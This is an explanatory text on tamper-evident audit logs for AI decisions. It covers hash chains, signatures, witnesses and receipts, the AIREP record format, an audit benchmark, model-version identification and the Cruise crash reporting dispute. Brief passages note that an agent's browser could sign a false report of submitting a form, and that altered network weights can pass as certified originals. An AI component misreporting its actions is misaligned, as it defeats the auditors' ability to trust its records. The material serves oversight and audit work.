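Articles 12 and 19 do not require a log in which an alteration would show. Anyone with write access can edit an ordinary log file without leaving a trace in it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text or file into a short number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a chain, the hash h of each entry e also covers the hash of the entry before it:

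$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The table shows a chain of three loan decisions, with invented hashes of four characters in place of the usual 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 1: approve | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Application 2: approve | 7a1c | e40b |
| 3 | Application 3: refuse | e40b | 93d5 |

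If somebody changes entry 2 to "refuse", its content no longer produces the hash e40b, which entry 3 still contains. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 pointing to an entry that doesn't exist. But if somebody edits entry 2 and then recomputes the hashes of entries 2 and 3, the chain is consistent again, and only somebody who kept the old value 93d5 can detect the change. Deleting entry 3 doesn't even require recomputing hashes, because the first two entries already form a valid chain.

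Digital signatures stop outsiders from rebuilding the chain. The lender signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot sign the new hashes, but the lender can still alter the log because it holds the key.

The log needs an outside witness for that. Every evening, the lender might send a regulator the chain's length and last hash, here 3 and 93d5, to sign and date. The lender then can't change or delete any of the three entries without contradicting the signed statement. It can still rewrite new entries until the next signing, and it could show different chains to two witnesses who never compare their statements.

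Witness signatures do not cover a decision that was never logged. The applicant can guard against this by keeping a receipt, which is a signed statement containing the hash of the decision and its position in the chain. If the lender's log later has no matching entry, the receipt proves that one is missing.

| What went wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits or removes an entry in the middle | The hash chain |
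| An intruder rebuilds the chain or adds invented entries | Signatures, checked with a key the auditor trusts |
| The lender rebuilds the chain or cuts off its end | A witness's statement, for entries up to its date |
| The lender announces a decision, but the record never reaches the disk | A receipt that the applicant kept |
| The lender records something false from the start | None of these |

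### Receipts that survive a crash

A program that announces a decision before storing it can lose the record if it crashes in between, but waiting for the disk first delays every decision. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured this trade-off with a prototype that checks requests against a fixed policy. The operator chooses when the prototype answers, and each signed receipt states whether the record was already on disk. The figures below come from one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, running four threads.

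| When the program answers | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After handing the record to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After forcing the record onto the disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

More threads did not help, because the program writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads it still stored about 243 records a second, and the median wait grew to 32 milliseconds.

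This hardly matters for a lender, since 242 a second is about 21 million decisions a day. A car that classifies ten images a second would also have time. A service that handles tens of thousands of requests a second would have to either risk losing some records or write them to disk in batches and hold back each receipt until its batch was stored.

The prototype also makes audits quick. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, and it signs that hash. Building and signing a tree for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. To check that a record belongs to the tree, an auditor needs only that record and 17 other hashes, because 17 doublings are enough to cover 100,000 records. The check took 4 microseconds. The lender can thus prove that one applicant's record is in the log without handing over the other applicants' files.

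Beshane rebuilt the tool after an earlier paper reported speeds that the paper's released code did not reproduce. Beshane acknowledges that the prototype alone would not detect an operator restoring an old copy of the whole log, and that it accepts whatever model name and time the calling program supplies.

### Separate records for decision, control, execution and effect

Even an intact entry can be ambiguous. Suppose a guard program checks the forms the delivery firm's parking-permit agent wants to submit, and the log contains the entry "form blocked". This may mean that the guard decided to block the form, that it sent the order, that the browser obeyed, or that the city received nothing. In *AIREP*, Abak (2026) proposes a format that requires a separate record for each of these. The version Abak described in August centred on a single decision record. Version 0.2, released for testing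 in September, introduced the separate records.

A Decision record states the guard's decision and the policy it cited. A Control record reports that one side sent an instruction or that the other side received it. An Execution record contains the browser's own report of what it did, and an Effect record reports what somebody observed afterwards, such as an application in the city's system. A record of one step does not establish that the next step happened.

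The Control record contains a hash of the action the guard authorised, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action the browser carried out. If the guard approved a permit for one van and the browser requested two, the hashes differ. A separate program compares all the records and gives each check one of five results: satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. If there is no Execution record, the result is "missing". The program does not conclude that the agent did nothing, since the browser may have submitted the form without reporting it.

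AIREP also grades each record by how well it is protected. The lowest grade requires a consistent hash, the middle one a signature from a key that the auditor accepts, and the highest an independent witness for the chain. Abak stresses that even a record with the highest grade can be false. For example, a browser with a valid key can sign a report that it submitted a form when it did not. An Effect record from the same browser would add little support for the report, but a confirmation signed by the city would corroborate it.

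The format is still experimental. One outside developer has written a program that produces records in version 0.1.2, and another has written a checker for version 0.2. The checker gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the exception to a mistake in the expected result. No outside producer and checker have yet worked together on the same version, and Abak has not measured speed or storage.

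### Whether the records answer an auditor's questions

A log can be intact and unambiguous but still lack information an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how easily a reviewer might overlook this, using 64 synthetic cases of decisions by AI agents in eight record formats. Each case raises eight questions, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy, and with which version of the model and prompt. The records contain the answers to all eight questions in eight of the cases, and in the other 56 Solozobov removed something or introduced a contradiction.

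Only eight of the 64 cases were complete. A check for just a trace of the decision accepted those eight and wrongly accepted 48 others, or 75% of all cases. A check for a valid data structure did equally badly, and a check for a ledger entry wrongly accepted 32 cases, or 50%. Two stricter checks accepted only the complete cases. One required four kinds of document, and the other applied validation rules written for each format.

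These percentages don't measure how often real logs are incomplete. A check that accepted everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases because Solozobov made that share incomplete. Each of the three weak checks also gave the same result in all eight formats for each kind of damage, so the benchmark contains only eight different tests of them rather than 64.

When the model and prompt versions were missing, the trace check and the structure check still accepted all eight records. Solozobov's own scorer, which judges each question separately, accepted no incomplete cases. But it judged only 56% of the individual questions correctly, and 37.5% when version information was missing.

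### Which model made the decision

A certificate covers one set of weights. In Le and Cao's experiment, retraining a small network with another seed could change its certified share by tens of percentage points while its accuracy barely changed. If the car's log records only "sign classifier", nobody can tell which certificate, if any, applied to a decision.

A version number such as 2.3 is better, but it relies on the supplier to change it whenever the weights change. Murray's altered networks behaved almost exactly like the originals and received false certificates, and a supplier could deliver such weights under the old number. Anyone who had the hash of the original weights file could detect the change by comparing it with the hash of the delivered file.

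The settings also matter. For the smoothed sign classifier, they include the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the required radius. For the request classifier, they include the threshold for answering. Numerical precision matters too, since Murray's method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic. The firm can put these settings in one file with the hash of the weights, and add that file's hash to every log entry. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the added hash takes 32 bytes.

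If another company runs the model, the application's owner can log only the version name that the company reports. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on language models whose makers may update them without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the assessed configuration. Practitioners seem to regard this as a gap. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from earlier research and showed them to 128 practitioners, whose comments led to a 44th, on external components and suppliers.

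An auditor can check whether the model version named in a log made the logged decisions by running the logged inputs through the archived copy of that version and comparing the answers. Suppose the log names version 2.3, but version 2.4 made the decisions, and the two agree on 98% of inputs. The chance that 100 randomly chosen decisions all match is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 150 decisions it falls to about 5%. The test requires the original inputs, the archived weights and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, so it suits the sign classifier better than a language model that picks its words partly at random.

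### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of this, and a dispute followed about what the company had shown regulators.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order of 24 October 2023, Cruise showed officials video that ended with the first stop at a meeting the day after the crash. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video from the start. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection,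 and had not pointed out the dragging.

The written reports were less open to dispute. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

A hash chain would not have prevented this. If a witness had signed the length and last hash of the recording that night, the department could have discovered that a clip was incomplete, but only by asking for the signed statement and comparing it with the clip. The car's own interpretation of the crash was also wrong, and a signed log entry recording that interpretation would still have passed every test of origin and integrity. According to Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, the software had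 classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

Regulators therefore need a right to obtain the record itself. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and to retain data, and can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. They do not cover cars, and an order to retain data cannot recover data that a company has already deleted.

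### Keeping everything, or less

One reason to keep every log entry is that nobody knows in advance which ones an investigation will need. But a complete log of loan applications also contains detailed information about every applicant, which thieves may steal and staff may misuse.

Abak warns that storing only hashes does not hide content that somebody can guess. Suppose each entry is the hash of an applicant's income and debt, both rounded to the nearest $1,000 and between $0 and $200,000. There are only 201 × 201, or about 40,000, possible entries, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second.

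The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each application before hashing it. The lender stores the salt and the application outside the chain and deletes both when the retention period ends. The hash remains, so the chain stays intact, but nobody can test guesses against the hash any more. AIREP's core format does not include salted hashes, though Abak suggests they may be appropriate alongside it.

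Fairness checks raise a similar conflict. The amended Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias where this is strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The lender would still have its four running totals after the deletion, but an auditor who doubted them could no longer recompute them from the data.

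Storage costs matter more for cameras than for loans. If the delivery car classifies ten images a second for eight hours a day, its 32-by-32 images take up about 0.9 gigabytes a day, or 160 gigabytes in six months. Uncompressed two-megapixel originals would take up about 2,000 times as much, or more than 300 terabytes over the same six months.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a short entry for every decision, with the time, the output, the hashes and the certifier's result, and to keep full inputs only for alarms, complaints and a random sample. A random sample of 500 images a month gives the firm an error rate to within 6 points, however many images it deletes. The sample is much less useful for finding conflicts. If the firm keeps 1% of its images, a monitor that compares each new image with the stored ones will find about one conflicting pair in a hundred, and an auditor who searches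 the sample afterwards will find about one in ten thousand.
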